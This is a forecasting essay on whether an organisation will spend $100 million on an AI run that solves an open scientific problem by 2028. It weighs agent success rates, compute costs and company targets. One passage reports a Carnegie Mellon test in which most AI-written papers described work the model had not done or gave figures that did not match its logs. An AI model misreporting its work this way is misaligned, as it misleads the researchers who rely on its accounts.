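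| Event | Low | Middle | High | Answer with low value | Answer with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 40% | 60% | 80% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Computers | 90% | 95% | 99% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Choice | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Result | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.1% | 5.7% |

With the middle values, the answer is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 3.4%. Doubling any input doubles the answer, so the input with the widest range relative to its size matters most. Here that is the organisation's choice to spend, where the high value is ten times the low one. The availability of computers hardly matters. The answer would be about 0.2% if every input took its low value and about 20% if every input took its high value.

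The formula needs the chance that someone spends the money if a capable model exists, which is easy to confuse with the overall chance that someone spends it. Suppose the chance is 20% if a capable model exists but only 5% if none does. The overall chance is then 14%. Using 14% in the formula would give 2.4% instead of 3.4%, because it would count the possible lack of a capable model twice.

Splitting a forecast into many steps can also make the final probability too low, because people rarely give any step a probability near 100%. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, even if several are nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. A cruder estimate, such as how fast spending would have to grow, is a useful check on the product. To reach $100 million by the end of 2028, the largest run in mathematics would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year from $6.5 million in September 2026.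 Outside mathematics, spending would have to grow about 17-fold a year from the $100,000 that each of Anthropic's cryptographic attacks cost, so a low probability is reasonable there.

### Evidence about capability

The most detailed recent evidence on research ability comes from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models.

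A straight line through the two figures for the longer tasks reaches 90% in about April 2028. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and these two may not be comparable. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. A task that takes a person less than a day is also very different from a scientific problem that whole fields have failed to solve for decades.

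Broader measures also show steady improvement. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year Epoch has measured since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But nobody knows what score a model would need to solve a particular open problem.

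AI progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress in other fields. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that AI should improve especially fast in mathematics because a formal proof is either valid or invalid, which gives developers a clear signal to train on.

A test at Carnegie Mellon University supports that caution. Ten specialists from US national laboratories supplied 15 open problems in fields including plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Nine AI systems worked on them with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit, and none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, Inc. Russia reports. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because the model described work it hadn't done. Some papers contained figures that didn't match the model's logs.

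The test is less informative about large runs. All the attempts together took about 2,000 hours, or some 15 hours per paper, while the Navier–Stokes agents could have worked for hundreds of thousands of hours. Inc. Russia reports that extra time didn't help, since DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours and did badly while Astra had a median of 1.3 hours and did best. But DeepSeek is the weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show whether more time helps a given model. Astra also judged the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

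### Evidence about computers and spending

Several companies probably already have enough chips for a $100 million run. At vLLM's estimate of $2.31 an hour for a GB300, $100 million pays for about 43 million chip-hours. A 30-day run would therefore need about 60,000 chips and 126 megawatts, or 15% of the capacity of OpenAI's Abilene site. A run that reached $100 million at list prices would probably need far fewer chips, because list prices seem to be well above the cost of running them. As new sites open, such runs will need a smaller share of available capacity by 2028.

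Willingness to spend is harder to judge. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. A company with 1,000 researchers following this pattern would use at least $3.3 million worth a day, or $100 million in about a month. A run on that scale is therefore well within the ordinary budget of a large AI company, but the company would have to give up a lot of its own research to pay for it. OpenAI's researchers value that work highly. When asked how much of their team's computing they would give up to keep their agents for three months, their median answer was 30%.

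Companies' targets are useful evidence if they are clearly defined. In October 2025, Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported the next day. In the September 2026 instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

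Meeting a target on time makes the next one more credible, but OpenAI judged its own result, and "can carry out" doesn't specify how often the agents succeed. A month later, they failed at about two-thirds of tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Success would make large runs outside mathematics more likely to work. It would also increase AI research's demand for chips, which might leave fewer for problems in physics or medicine.

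Calls for restraint could reduce spending regardless of what the models can do. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. TheZvi's *AI #197* describes a second essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on what he thinks AI legislation should contain. Neither the call nor the essay limits runs. A forecaster should reduce the estimated chance of spending by much more in response to a law that restricts large groups of agents than in response to an essay in favour of one.

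### Evidence about correct and public results

A run can use many agents and still be far from solving a problem, as recent work in biology shows. In October OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research used 1,946 agents to analyse existing mouse-brain data in 32 minutes, producing leads for laboratory tests, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). If each agent wrote as quickly as those in the Navier–Stokes run, the output would cost about $8,000. The run would fail the good question's conditions on both spending and results. When a result needs laboratory work, the computation has to finish well before the deadline. If testing takes a year, a run that ends in January 2028 is too late for a result in 2028.

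An organisation may also keep a correct result secret. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details yet (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its unreleased models had found a new theoretical attack on mathematical problems used in encryption, though nobody could yet use it in practice.

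Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. A forecasting question that required a published method and its cost would therefore resolve No, but a question about whether AI companies had discovered something important in cryptography might resolve Yes. A forecaster who wants to predict discoveries rather than announcements should ask both questions and expect different answers.

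### Where extrapolation is weak

Only one concentrated run with a published token count is known to have cost more than $1 million at list prices. A single case is not enough to calculate a growth rate, and the factors of 3.2 and 17 above are only the growth that the forecast requires. Most published costs come from the companies themselves, and some leave out failed attempts. If a company had spent $50 million on a failed run without disclosing it, a $100 million run would be more plausible, but it would be less likely to succeed.

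Extrapolating from a short trend can give absurd results. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose by 62% between September and October 2026. At that monthly rate, it would grow about 330-fold in a year, to nearly $800,000 a day.

Better models can also make a $100 million run less likely. Suppose a problem would cost $1 billion to solve now and the cost falls tenfold each year. It would cost $100 million in a year and $10 million in two. An organisation that isn't in a hurry would wait for the lower price, so perhaps nobody would ever spend $100 million on it. Cheap runs already appear to have solved some important problems. Among OpenAI's October results, Leech and colleagues count apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

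The good question could therefore resolve No because AI improved faster than expected. Anyone who mainly cares about scientific progress should drop the spending condition or ask a second question without it.

### Current forecasts, fast and slow

The following forecasts can help to estimate the chance that a capable model exists, though none is about a $100 million run. The earliest are for superintelligence, which usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. According to VentureBeat, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, brought his forecast forward on November 25 after keeping to nearly the same timeline for almost two decades. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is for something more limited, an automated researcher that people would still supervise.

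Forecasts about mathematics use narrower definitions. In March 2026, traders in the Manifold market on Epoch's list gave a 56% chance that AI would solve a top-tier problem by the end of 2027. This predates the major results of 2026, so it is more useful as an example of a clear definition than as a current estimate. Among the slower views, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* considers vastly superhuman mathematical AI a serious possibility within four to eight years, even if AI does not speed up its own development. The Metaculus date of December 2035 for an independent AI solution to a Millennium problem is at the slow end of that range.

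Forecasters can correctly predict what will happen by a deadline and still miss what comes just after it. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked how many problems on Epoch's list AI would have solved by May 1, 2026. The 118 forecasters put the chance of two or more at about 37%, and they were right to favour the lower count, since the answer was one or none. Less than three weeks after the deadline, OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture.

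A forecaster can combine such views by giving each a probability. Suppose a capable model for the good question is 80% likely to exist if OpenAI meets its 2028 target and 40% likely if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives OpenAI a 50% chance of meeting the target gets 60%, the middle value in the table. A 90% chance gives 76%, and a 10% chance gives 44%. With the other inputs unchanged, those last two figures produce final forecasts of 4.3% and 2.5%. A large disagreement about AI progress therefore changes this forecast less than a modest disagreement about what organisations will pay for. Fast progress could also raise or lower the other inputs.

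### Signs that should change an estimate

The most informative early sign would be a disclosed run of at least $30 million on any single problem, because the choice to spend is the most uncertain input. Suppose there is a 60% chance of seeing such a run by the end of 2027 if an organisation will spend $100 million outside mathematics by the end of 2028, and a 15% chance if none will. The run is four times as likely in the first case, so seeing one would multiply the odds of the $100 million spending by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. The probability of that spending would rise from 20% to 50%, and the final answer from 3.4% to 8.6%.

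If no such run appears by the end of 2027, that is also evidence, and it lowers the chance of the larger spending from 20% to about 11% and the final estimate to 1.8%. A forecaster who writes down these numbers in advance will find it harder to explain away the absence of a run.

A contract or prize that pays tens of millions of dollars for a solution to a named problem should also raise the estimate, since it gives companies a reason other than publicity to spend. A repeat of the Carnegie Mellon test should raise it too, if several papers meet every condition and people do the judging. Laboratories that can test thousands of candidates a week would help most in biology and materials science. A report of one problem attempted at several budgets, including the failures, would be especially valuable if the success rate kept rising as spending passed $1 million.

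The estimate should fall if models start solving problems on the list for a few thousand dollars each, or if a company reports that $10 million of computation on one of them produced nothing useful. Long pauses on agents with tools would leave less time before the deadline. The estimate should also fall if companies stop publishing token counts, even if runs are getting larger, because the forecast question requires the spending to be public.

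OpenAI's next announcement about its automated researcher would be strong evidence of capability if it showed that the system completes most research projects that last several weeks and were chosen by outsiders. If the announcement says only that the system "can" do such work, and gives no success rate, the forecast should change much less.
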